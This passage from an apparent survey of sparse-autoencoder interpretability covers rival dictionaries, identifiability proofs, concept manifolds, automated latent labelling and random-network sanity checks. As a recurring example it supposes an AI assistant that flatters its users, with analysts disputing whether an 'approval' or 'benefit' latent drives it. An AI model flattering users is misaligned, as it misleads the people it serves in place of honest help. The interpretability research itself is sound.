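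The tie also depends on the data. Sparsity favours the first dictionary if characters nearly always face one of the four main compass points, because it then usually needs one latent at strength 1, while the turned dictionary needs two with a total strength of 1.41.

If an SAE has enough latents for all eight directions, the L1 penalty favours having both sets, because the average total strength falls to about 1.05. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result for activations spread evenly over a sphere. The penalty leaves the same small shortfall in the reconstruction along each axis. In a plane, a diagonal direction can reduce both shortfalls together, and each unit of strength along it initially reduces the reconstruction error by √2 times the penalty it adds. Their proof covers the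 L1 penalty but not TopK.

The number of directions can also grow without limit if an SAE is allowed to activate fewer latents than the concept has dimensions. On the compass, with only one active latent, rebuilding every point to within 0.1 takes 32 directions, and to within 0.05 takes 63. A growing number of directions may therefore reflect a closer approximation to one circle rather than more concepts.

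Mistral-7B arranges the months in a circle, as it does the days of the week. Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 latents that respond to month names from an SAE trained on the model. The 12 most important contributed only 28 percent of the set's activity on those names. Dalili and Mahdavi propose replacing single directions with small subspaces, so that one unit can hold a whole circle. In their own autoencoder, a single unit contained all twelve months in calendar order. Different choices of axes inside a unit then no longer count as different concepts. Their method reduced absorption on GPT-2 but made reconstruction worse.

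### Proxy functions and thermometers

Quine's general method for making changes of this kind uses a proxy function, which pairs each object with exactly one object, possibly a different one. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, explains it with the sentence "London is foggy". The function pairs London with Mount Everest, Everest with the moon, and the moon with London. We then take "London" to refer to Everest, and "is foggy" to apply to anything that a foggy thing is paired with. The sentence is true in the same circumstances as before, because the change to the predicate cancels the change to the name.

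The compass dictionaries also differ in ways that cancel out. Rotating the directions alone would move every reconstructed point, but the strengths change to compensate, so the reconstructed activation stays the same.

However, proxy functions are much easier to find than alternative dictionaries. Any one-to-one pairing of objects will do for Quine, but a new dictionary must also keep its codes sparse and its strengths non-negative. Rotating the directions of two active latents within a plane doesn't increase the number of latents needed. But if an analyst randomly rotated all the directions of a dictionary with hundreds of dimensions and left the activations unchanged, most activations would probably need many more latents than before.

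Reynolds doubts that even Quine's reinterpretations fit the evidence equally well. Someone who got strong evidence that Everest had never existed would still agree that London is foggy, but would no longer accept a reinterpretation of that sentence that refers to Everest. One could repair the proxy function by having it pair London with itself if Everest doesn't exist. Reynolds replies that the new sentence would still support inferences that the original doesn't, because it brings in additional objects and so can be wrong in additional ways.

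Similarly, if every character in the compass example faces somewhere between east and north, the first dictionary needs only "east" and "north". The turned dictionary needs three latents, including "north-west" and "south-east", though no character ever faces either way. An analyst can still convert each code into the other, but now has a reason to prefer the simpler dictionary.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted that we can connect words with things in more than one way, but he thought this was harmless. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He compared choosing between this scheme and the ordinary one to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the existence of two scales doesn't mean that temperature is unreal.

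Pietroski (1994) spells out the comparison with temperature scales in *A Defense of Derangement*. There is no fact about which scale is correct, but there can still be a fact about how warm the water is. He quotes Davidson's remark that indeterminacy shows "that certain apparent distinctions are not significant". Davidson's example is that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do too, because the gaps are still equal.

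This suggests checking whether any claim about a model's concepts stays true when it is converted from one dictionary to another. A day at 20°C is warmer than a day at 10°C in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it is "twice as warm" only in Celsius, since the Fahrenheit figures are 68 and 50. Similarly, turning the compass axes preserves the angles between points, so north-east still lies halfway between north and east, but whether north-east is "made of two concepts" depends on which directions are chosen as axes.

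An analyst also has to use a scale consistently. The first dictionary's code for north-east has 0.707 in each of its first two places. If an analyst applies those strengths to the first two directions of the turned dictionary, the result is due north.

Davidson's comparison works only for dictionaries that convert into each other. He also recognised a more troublesome kind of indeterminacy, in which the same sentence is true on one interpretation and false on another. If someone calls emeralds "blue", we can take the speaker to mean green and be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought that nothing in the world determines which interpretation is correct, so long as the interpreter is consistent.

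Analysts face a similar choice with the assistant that flatters its users. One analyst can label a latent "approval" and conclude that the assistant correctly expects flattery to win approval, while another can label it "benefit" and conclude that the assistant wrongly expects flattery to do the user good. The difference in labels offsets the difference in beliefs, so both analysts predict the same behaviour except where winning approval and benefiting the user call for different actions. In those cases they disagree about what the assistant will do, so no conversion rule can remove the disagreement.

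### Circles, helices and tiles

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask how SAEs handle concepts that form curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B they found a circle for the days of the week, a helix for years and a curved surface for colours. These shapes affect the model's predictions, which shifted gradually when the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next.

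An SAE *captures* such a shape if a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions in the shape's subspace, can rebuild every point on it. An SAE *tiles* the shape if different latents cover different parts of it. Tiling can be *shattering*, where separate regions use almost entirely separate latents, or *dilution*, where many latents overlap and no small group is enough. Both compass dictionaries tile their circle by these definitions, because the plane has two dimensions and each quarter of the circle uses a different pair of latents.

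Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data. They made 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and combined them in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with different limits on the number of active latents. Capture worked best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared latents and each shape broke up, and when more were active, the codes became diluted.

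They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents. None captured the shapes compactly. Reconstructions kept improving as the researchers added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupies, which is the pattern of dilution. In the case of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

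Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains much of the disagreement between training runs. If several sets of tiles can cover the same curve, SAEs with different starting points may learn different but equally valid sets. Their appendix offers some support by comparing different SAEs. The directions matched poorly, and so did the latents' activity on random text. When they looked only at activity on points from one known shape, the SAEs agreed closely, and their different tiles preserved much the same arrangement of points.

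That is good evidence that the SAEs describe the same curves, at least for shapes the researchers already knew about. It is weaker evidence that the sets of tiles are equally valid. The comparison used different kinds of SAE, not runs that differed only in their seed, and it did not test whether analysts using two sets of tiles would predict the model's behaviour equally well. Some sets may also be worse than others, since the SAEs cover the curves in a fragmented and partly redundant way.

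To compare two sets of tiles, an analyst must first find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which they used to find latents that fire together, or avoid firing together, more than their overall frequencies would explain. Grouping latents by similar direction works poorly, because latents on opposite sides of the same circle point in opposite directions. The Ising method recovered the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. They call it a workaround, because latents that take part in several shapes make the groups less distinct.

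Treating tiles as separate concepts can also make a difference in notation look like a conflict. To turn a character from east to north, an analyst has to remove "east" and add "north" at the same time. Adding "north" alone gives the point (1, 1), which is off the circle, and the model may never have produced such an activation. Adding "north-west" alone with the turned dictionary gives a different point off the circle. The model may respond differently to the two edits, but that doesn't mean the dictionaries disagree, since each can describe both edits correctly.

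### Comparing every network that fits

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines when two explanations are the same. An implementation of an explanation is any network that the explanation correctly describes. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one is within some small distance ε of an implementation of the other.

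Sun and Toneva apply the criterion to algorithms, but we can also apply it to dictionaries. Any network that represents facing directions on the compass circle fits both compass dictionaries, so the dictionaries are equivalent as descriptions of that circle. Suppose one analyst adds that the network computes "east" and "north" in separate parts and combines them later. A network that computes the angle in one step still fits the circle, but it doesn't fit this claim. The two accounts no longer have the same implementations, so they differ in more than notation.

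Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity. It makes variants of a model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the model's internal activity is closer to its variant's or to a second model's. If the two models work in the same way, the variant should be the closer match about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

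Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list and two relied on counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all with at least 96 percent accuracy. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while sorting networks scored only 0.01 against counting networks. Comparing internal activity therefore separated networks that correct answers alone could not have separated.

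Congruity can't settle a dispute about axes, however, because it counts two sets of activations as similar if a linear map turns one into the other. A 45-degree rotation is such a map, so by definition it counts as only a difference in notation. Sun and Toneva also stress that equivalence depends on the level of detail at which someone describes a network. A small software package from 2026, *gavagai*, counts the admissible alignments between two dictionaries, and the count likewise depends on how the user defines equivalent latents.

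### Sorting the observed disagreements

Most of the differences that researchers have found between dictionaries don't amount to conflicts by these tests.

| Observed difference | Likely relation | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| One "punctuation" latent, or separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks | Finer division | No |
| A "make sure" latent that a smaller dictionary lacks | Missing entry in a partial list | No |
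| Unstable latents that cover a repeatable region | Different axes, at least in part | Probably not |
| A "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" | Finer division with a misleading label | Only until someone corrects the label |
| Six latents for colours and shapes, or nine for their combinations | Different ways of dividing the same inputs | Yes, if analysts predict different handling of new combinations |
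| Latents grouped by customer and teacher, or by approval and benefit | Rival claims about what guides behaviour | Yes, if the groupings lead to different predictions |

The conclusion about unstable latents is the least certain, because a network may have its own axes even where SAEs disagree about them. In artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues grouped examples in which only one unstable latent was active, and this partly recovered the true directions where the SAEs disagreed.

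Latents that match nothing in another run need further tests. The orphan latent for Supreme Court citations, for example, might represent something the other dictionary lacks, or it might cover part of a region that the other dictionary divides differently. Stitching it into the other dictionary would help to distinguish these two cases.

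## When a sparse decomposition is provably unique

Mathematics might settle some of these disputes without further experiments. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents. If language models met the assumptions, the premise of equal fit would be false, and disagreement between well-trained SAEs would be a sign of error. Proofs of identifiability exist, some older than SAEs, but they apply to a network only if its activations meet their conditions.

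### Two codes from one dictionary

Two analysts who share a dictionary can still disagree about the code. Suppose a dictionary for a plane has the directions

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = (0, 1), \quad f_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}(-3, 1)$$

with the labels "French", "contract" and "contract in another language". The activation (1, 1) then has two codes:

$$(1, 1) = f_1 + f_2 = 4 f_1 + \sqrt{10}\, f_3$$

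Both codes have two active latents and no reconstruction error. An analyst would read one as a French contract and the other as something intensely French that is also a contract in another language.

The problem is easy to miss in practice because the encoder always returns one code. But the encoder is only a quick way to find strengths that suit the dictionary, and a different encoder trained for the same dictionary might return the other code. One could break the tie by preferring the code with the smaller total strength, which is 2 for the sensible code and about 7.2 for the odd one. That adds a standard beyond accuracy and the number of active latents, and there are several to choose from, which can rank codes differently. For example, strengths of 3.5 and 0.2 have a smaller sum than 1.9 and 1.9 but a larger sum of squares.

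A more principled proposal replaces sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to send the code to someone who already has the dictionary. In an efficient scheme, an event with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so common latents and strengths take fewer bits than rare ones. Suppose that "French", when active, has a strength near 1 half of the time and near 4 one time in 64, and that each of the other two latents has the strength needed here half of the times it fires. Sending the strengths then takes 1 + 1 = 2 bits for the sensible code and 6 + 1 = 7 bits for the odd one.

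The receiver also has to know which latents are active. If "contract" fires on one input in 1,024 and "contract in another language" on one in 8, identifying them takes 10 and 3 bits. Leaving out what the codes have in common, the totals are about 12 bits for the sensible code and 10 for the odd one, so the odd code is now shorter. Description length therefore breaks the tie, but the result depends on which texts the researcher used to estimate the frequencies. When codes have different numbers of active latents, it also depends on how finely the researcher rounds the strengths. Description length can't separate the two sets of compass axes if characters face every direction equally often, because the latents in both dictionaries then fire equally often and with the same range of strengths.

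### When a dictionary allows only one code

The plane has room for only two independent directions, and the dictionary has three. A condition called the restricted isometry property rules out this kind of overlap. It requires that, for some δ below 1,

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse vector of strengths *z*, where *D* is the matrix of directions. In words, turning a sparse code into an activation hardly changes its length. Any small group of directions must therefore be close to perpendicular, even though the whole dictionary can't be.

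Suppose that *z* and *z′* each have at most *k* active latents and reconstruct the same activation. Their difference has at most 2*k* non-zero entries, and *D* maps it to zero. If the property holds for all vectors with up to 2*k* non-zero entries, the difference must have length zero, so the codes are the same. If each code instead reconstructs the activation with an error of at most ε, the codes can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). The example in the plane lacks this property, because its two codes differ by (−3, 1, −√10), a vector of length about 4.5 that the dictionary maps to zero.

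A dictionary with separate latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" fails for the same reason, since the third direction is a combination of the other two. Real dictionaries are hard to check because they have so many possible sets of active latents. A dictionary with 4,096 latents, of which 40 are active at a time, has about 3 × 10⁹⁶.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that a perfectly stable dictionary would not guarantee stable codes. They construct a dictionary in a *k*-dimensional subspace, with *k* perpendicular directions and two extra directions in the plane spanned by two of them. Any reconstruction can use either the original pair in that plane or the extra pair, so every continuous encoder that uses the plane has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents.

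The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. With 40 active latents and 768-dimensional activations, all of this dictionary's directions would lie in a 40-dimensional space, so an SAE using it could hardly reconstruct a language model's activations well. The alternative encoder may also need negative strengths, which ordinary SAEs don't allow.

### Why concepts must occur in different combinations

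So far the dictionary has been taken as given. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) give conditions under which the data determine the dictionary too. They assume that the data come from a dictionary of known size, that each vector uses at most *k* of its directions, and that no two such codes produce the same vector. They prove that enough varied samples then determine both the directions and the codes, up to reordering and rescaling. An earlier proof, by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, also required any rival dictionary to allow only one code per vector, which Hillar and Sommer do not assume.

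The argument is easiest to picture with two active latents at a time. The activations for French contracts, at varying strengths, lie in the plane spanned by the directions for "French" and "contract". A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so with enough activations, at least one pair must reconstruct several of them and therefore span the same plane. That pair could still consist of different directions within the plane. But the activations for French recipes lie in a second plane, which meets the first only along the "French" direction, so any rival dictionary must include that direction.

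If French text occurred only in contracts, there would be no second plane, and the direction for "French" would not be uniquely determined. The relative strengths also have to vary. If "French" and "contract" were always present in the same proportion, the activations would lie on a line, and one latent could reconstruct them all.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) states the condition on combinations precisely. For each latent, the sets of active latents that include it must have no other latent in common. Not every combination has to occur. If six latents are arranged in a ring and only neighbours are ever active together, each latent belongs to two pairs that share only that latent, so six of the fifteen possible pairs are enough. The paper also proves that the result holds with noise, with errors in the recovered directions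 that grow in proportion to the noise.

Their theorem applies to the coloured shapes, where the choice was between a dictionary of six simple concepts and one of nine combinations. Suppose the colours and shapes are perpendicular directions that vary in strength independently, and each of the nine combinations occurs 16 times, each time with a different ratio of colour to shape. Any dictionary of six latents that reconstructs these 144 activations with at most two active at a time must then consist of the three colours and the three shapes. With enough data, a dictionary of seven latents must include at least four of these directions, and a dictionary of eight must include at least two. The theorem doesn't guarantee any of them for nine latents, but the dictionary of nine combinations still can't reconstruct these data exactly, because the strengths vary independently.

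Garfinkle and Hillar show that if the directions and strengths are drawn at random from continuous distributions, a large enough sample has a unique sparse solution with probability one. But their general result requires more data than anyone could collect, about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ activations for 4,096 latents with 40 active. That many is guaranteed to be enough, but a smaller sample may well be enough too. Checking that a particular solution meets the theorem's conditions would also confirm that it is unique, but there is no known efficient way to do this in the general case.

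### Whether training finds the solution

A unique solution is useful only if an SAE can find it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that even the best possible SAE can miss the concepts that generated the data. In one of their examples, a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. At strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, these two nearly cancel, leaving 0.2 in the second concept's direction. The SAE rebuilds the activation perfectly, but its code gives the second concept a strength of 0.2 and leaves out the third. Cui and colleagues also prove that, for similarly arranged networks, the best SAE is unique and recovers every concept as concepts become so rare that they almost never occur together.

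The SAE shouldn't be faulted for the missing concept, because an input with the second concept at 0.2 and no third concept would produce the same activation. The network's later layers couldn't distinguish the two inputs from that activation alone. A dictionary of what the network represents therefore shouldn't always be judged against a list of the concepts in the input.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful result about training. Its method adjusts each latent's threshold to control how often the latent fires. The paper proves that this method recovers every concept if the activations are sparse mixtures of the kind its statistical model describes. A practical version, tested on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, also learned more consistent latents than the methods it was compared with. The proof does not establish whether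 language models' activations follow the statistical model.

Nelson and colleagues do not assume a true set of concepts. They call a type of SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, which researchers can measure. Since nobody can check every combination of latents, they apply the restricted isometry condition only to combinations that occur. For any two inputs, the latents active on either one must together be nearly perpendicular. Concepts must also occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. If two SAEs meet these conditions and have a small enough error on almost every input, their dictionaries and codes must nearly match, with the mismatch shrinking to zero as the error does.

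(When Nelson and colleagues later checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, they found that their assumption about varied strengths was too weak. A stronger version repaired the proof.)

They then changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways to bring it closer to the theory. They allowed negative strengths, so that one latent could replace two opposed ones. They added a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and swapped the one-step encoder for one that refines its code over five steps. Each SAE had 4,096 latents. The table shows the overlap in active latents between seeds after matching, calculated as the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

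| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia 160M | Overlap, DINOv2 | Error, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder too | over 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.148 |

The combined changes worked almost perfectly on artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, where a correct answer existed. With negative strengths alone, different seeds learned nearly the same directions, with an average similarity of 0.94, but their codes overlapped by only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues used a slower standard algorithm to find the codes for the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91. So most of that disagreement came from a weak encoder, and the dictionaries allowed little variation in the codes.

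On the language model, however, two ordinary TopK SAEs had an overlap of 0.40, meaning that they agreed on about 23 of their 40 active latents. Allowing negative strengths raised this to about 31, but SAEs with the five-step encoder, which had the lowest error, agreed on only about 22. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, and say that the SAEs may also be too small. The theorem can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it describes what happens as the error approaches zero, and these SAEs' error is still 15 to 18 percent of the activations' squared length.

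### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues extend the theory to rivals of different sizes. They postulate a dictionary of *M* directions from which a model builds its vector for every text exactly, using at most *K* at a time. These directions must also satisfy one half of the restricted isometry property, so that each vector has only one such code. Peng and colleagues call the dictionary's latents atomic features.

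Their main theorem concerns any rival that rebuilds every vector exactly and satisfies the same isometry condition. They call the rival efficient if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it has the same size and the same maximum number of active latents;
- it has a lower maximum;
- it is smaller and its maximum is less than 2*K*.

If the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, every other efficient dictionary contains the same latents in a different order. Removing even one latent would therefore force some text to use at least twice as many active latents as the original maximum.

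Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the two together. The word works until this person sees a tree in a field and has to describe it as "tree-and-pavement" with "no pavement". For typical directions, a smaller dictionary can require far more additional latents than this. With vectors of 3,072 numbers, as in one of the models the researchers tested, removing a tenth of the atoms would require more than 300 active latents for some texts.

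The theorem covers only some rival dictionaries. It doesn't apply to a larger dictionary with the same maximum, which could at least have extra latents that never fire. It also doesn't apply to a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", because those three directions break the isometry condition. Each compass dictionary breaks the condition too, since "east" and "west" cancel, so the theorem doesn't contradict the tie between those dictionaries. The theorem doesn't address curved concepts like compass direction, although Peng and colleagues argue that atoms whose strengths vary together could produce curves.

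The condition on combinations is also very demanding. Every set of *K* atoms must occur together, so there would have to be texts that combine, for example, John Coltrane, hash browns and trigonometric identities. The strengths must vary so much that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. A model with finitely many possible inputs can't satisfy this if *K* is at least 2, because finitely many vectors fit on finitely many lines. The explicit sample counts in Garfinkle and Hillar's work suggest that a finite version is possible, but it would still need a great many combinations.

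An SAE probably has far fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, about small dictionaries with a suitable number of active latents and nearly optimal error. Such a dictionary recovers an atom if the atom is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many.

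### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that common latents will reappear in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries trained on other data, and that broad latents lost to splitting will eventually return. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on a Gemini embedding model from Google and a Llama-based one from Nvidia, using about 90 million texts.

They found that about 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents persist in every larger dictionary. This result depends partly on the number of active latents, which they increased along with dictionary size. When they gave the smaller dictionary 128 active latents instead of 32, to match the largest ones, persistence fell from 73 to 59 percent for Gemini and from 69 to 64 percent for the Llama-based model. As the theory predicts, latents that fired more often were more likely to persist.

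The share of directions that persists in larger dictionaries also falls as the starting dictionary grows. For Gemini, it was 49 percent at 32,768 latents. But two dictionaries of that size trained from different seeds shared only 55 percent of their directions, so larger dictionaries preserved nearly as many as retraining at the same size did.

For the test on different data, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched, depending on which two collections were compared. For comparison, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and at most 15 percent of these matched. This is good evidence that sparse dictionaries depend less on the choice of texts than principal components do. The highest match rates may be inflated, however, because eight of the ten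 possible pairs of collections shared at least one source dataset.

Word prefixes provide the clearest example of a returning latent. Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best detected words starting with "a" and measured how often it fired on words with particular second letters.

| Latents in dictionary | Fires on "ah-" | Fires on "ab-" | Fires on "ap-" | Fires on "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
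| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, narrower latents had taken over most of the detection. The largest dictionary had both a general latent for "a" and separate latents for the longer prefixes. Results for cities and biological species also generally improved with dictionary size. On average, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents detected categories best at every level of the hierarchies.

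The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, which reduced the benefit of combining "a" and "ab" in one latent. Whether an SAE has a general latent for words starting with "a" can therefore depend on how many active latents the researcher allows. This supports the view that some splitting is an artefact of bad settings, and it means that the theory's predictions hold only if researchers choose that number well.

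### Uniqueness and the sparsity assumption

These tests support the atomic theory but don't show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem doesn't prove the postulate, and that the theorem's strong conclusion might even count as evidence against the postulate. Dictionaries could also share common latents because any sparse method would find patterns that are common in text. When Peng and colleagues compared their two embedding models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in one fired much like a latent in the other. Different networks may converge on the same atoms, but the overlap could also reflect the texts that both networks processed.

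Embedding models are also a limited test case. An embedding is a network's final output, so the network has no later layers that could use one dictionary's directions rather than another's. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

Even if atoms exist, data can fail to separate them. If two concepts always occur together, no method based on those data can tell them apart. A less extreme problem arises when one concept always accompanies another, as "dog" accompanies "labrador". Peng and colleagues show that the data then fix when each latent fires but not its direction. For any λ of at least 0,

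$$z_{dog}\,a_{dog} + z_{lab}\,a_{lab} = (z_{dog} + \lambda z_{lab})\,a_{dog} + z_{lab}\,(a_{lab} - \lambda a_{dog})$$

where each *a* is a direction and each *z* a strength. One dictionary has a direction for "labrador", while the other has a direction for "labrador" with some "dog" removed. Both latents fire on exactly the same inputs and would get the same label, but an analyst who strengthened them would push the network in different directions. "Approval" and "benefit" pose the more extreme problem if users in the data always like the answers that help them, and only those.

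Whether a network has an exact sparse dictionary that meets the theorems' conditions depends on the network and its inputs, not on the analyst's purpose. The assumption that it has one could be false. For instance, if activations were scattered evenly in every direction, no finite dictionary could express them all as exact sums of a few of its directions. Assuming sparsity is therefore a factual claim, unlike choosing Fahrenheit over Celsius. If the assumption holds exactly, only one dictionary is sparsest, and a follower of Quine can't claim that several are equally good by that standard. SAEs currently leave too much of the activations unexplained for anyone to know whether it holds.

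The analyst still supplies the standard. Some researchers justify it with a claim about how the data arise. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) assume that sparse hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant in a picture, generate the data. They argue that a trained network represents these variables linearly, and that sparse methods can then recover them. They admit that assuming such variables is "somewhat controversial". Even if their argument works, it shows that the dictionary matches the causes of the data, which may not be the units the network computes with.

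A network could have a unique sparsest dictionary and still compute with something else. Similarly, every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, but a baker who sells rolls by the dozen isn't necessarily thinking of 2 × 2 × 3. A proof that the dictionary is unique also wouldn't settle how to label its elements.

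## Readable labels and repeatability as grounds for preferring a dictionary

Nobody can yet check whether a language model's activations meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems. Researchers who trust a dictionary usually give the simpler reasons that its latents make sense to people and that similar latents appear when they train it again. Both properties are desirable, but a dictionary can have both and still divide a network's concepts wrongly.

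### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that several later studies use. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they then show another language model 40 short passages, marking the tokens on which the latent fired and how strongly, and ask for a short description. This costs about $200 per million latents. EleutherAI, the group behind the procedure, reports that the labels resemble human-written ones.

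A language model then scores each label by using it to predict where the latent fires in other passages. In *detection*, the model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. In *simulation*, an older method that takes more compute, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

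A latent's label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that the passages on which a latent fires most strongly often give a precise label that doesn't fit the weaker cases, while passages with a wide range of firing strengths can give one too vague to be useful. A label can describe what makes a latent fire or what the latent does to the output. In Gemma 2 9B, they found a latent that makes the model produce words connected with reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs on which it fires.

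Labelling is therefore a second translation, after the SAE's division of activations into latents. One analyst might label a latent "the user is pleased" and another might label it "the user has written something polite". If users are both pleased and polite, or neither, in 96 of a test's 100 passages, the two labels' scores can differ by at most four points. Blunt praise and courteous complaints separate the labels, but a test might contain neither. An analyst can write more such passages, so this is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy.

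A bad label can even get a perfect score. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. If a researcher tests the label "Socrates" on 100 random tokens, the latent has a 99 percent chance of firing on none of them. In that case, the judge gets a perfect score by predicting that the latent never fires. Researchers usually avoid this by including passages on which the latent fires.

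### Readable latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good label scores require a trained network. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same token recurred.

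They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the random networks scored worse relative to the trained ones.

One explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If an activation is a sum of two directions, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives another sum with the same strengths:

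$$W(z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2) = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2)$$

An SAE can then find sparse structure that came from the text rather than from the network's training. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear networks make their inputs even sparser. They do not determine which effect matters more.

In one of the random networks, a latent fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the label might conclude that a network with random weights had a concept of authority.

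Defenders of SAEs blamed the scoring. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that latents for single tokens are the easiest to label, and that random networks still have them. The discussion also cites a 2023 experiment in which Bricken and colleagues gave a one-layer model random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but could not make much sense of the others.

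Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. Latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained network than from a random one, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

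The random network does carry information about the token "Stark", so the "Stark" latent is not exactly an error. A good label score is evidence that a latent tracks something in the text, but the network need not have learned the concept or make any use of it. A latent labelled "approval" could score well just by firing on the word "approval".

### Readable latents with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's patterns stayed random while the directions and firing thresholds learned. In a third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity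 of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs. The concept score measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures how well researchers can change one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept score | Editing score |
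|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
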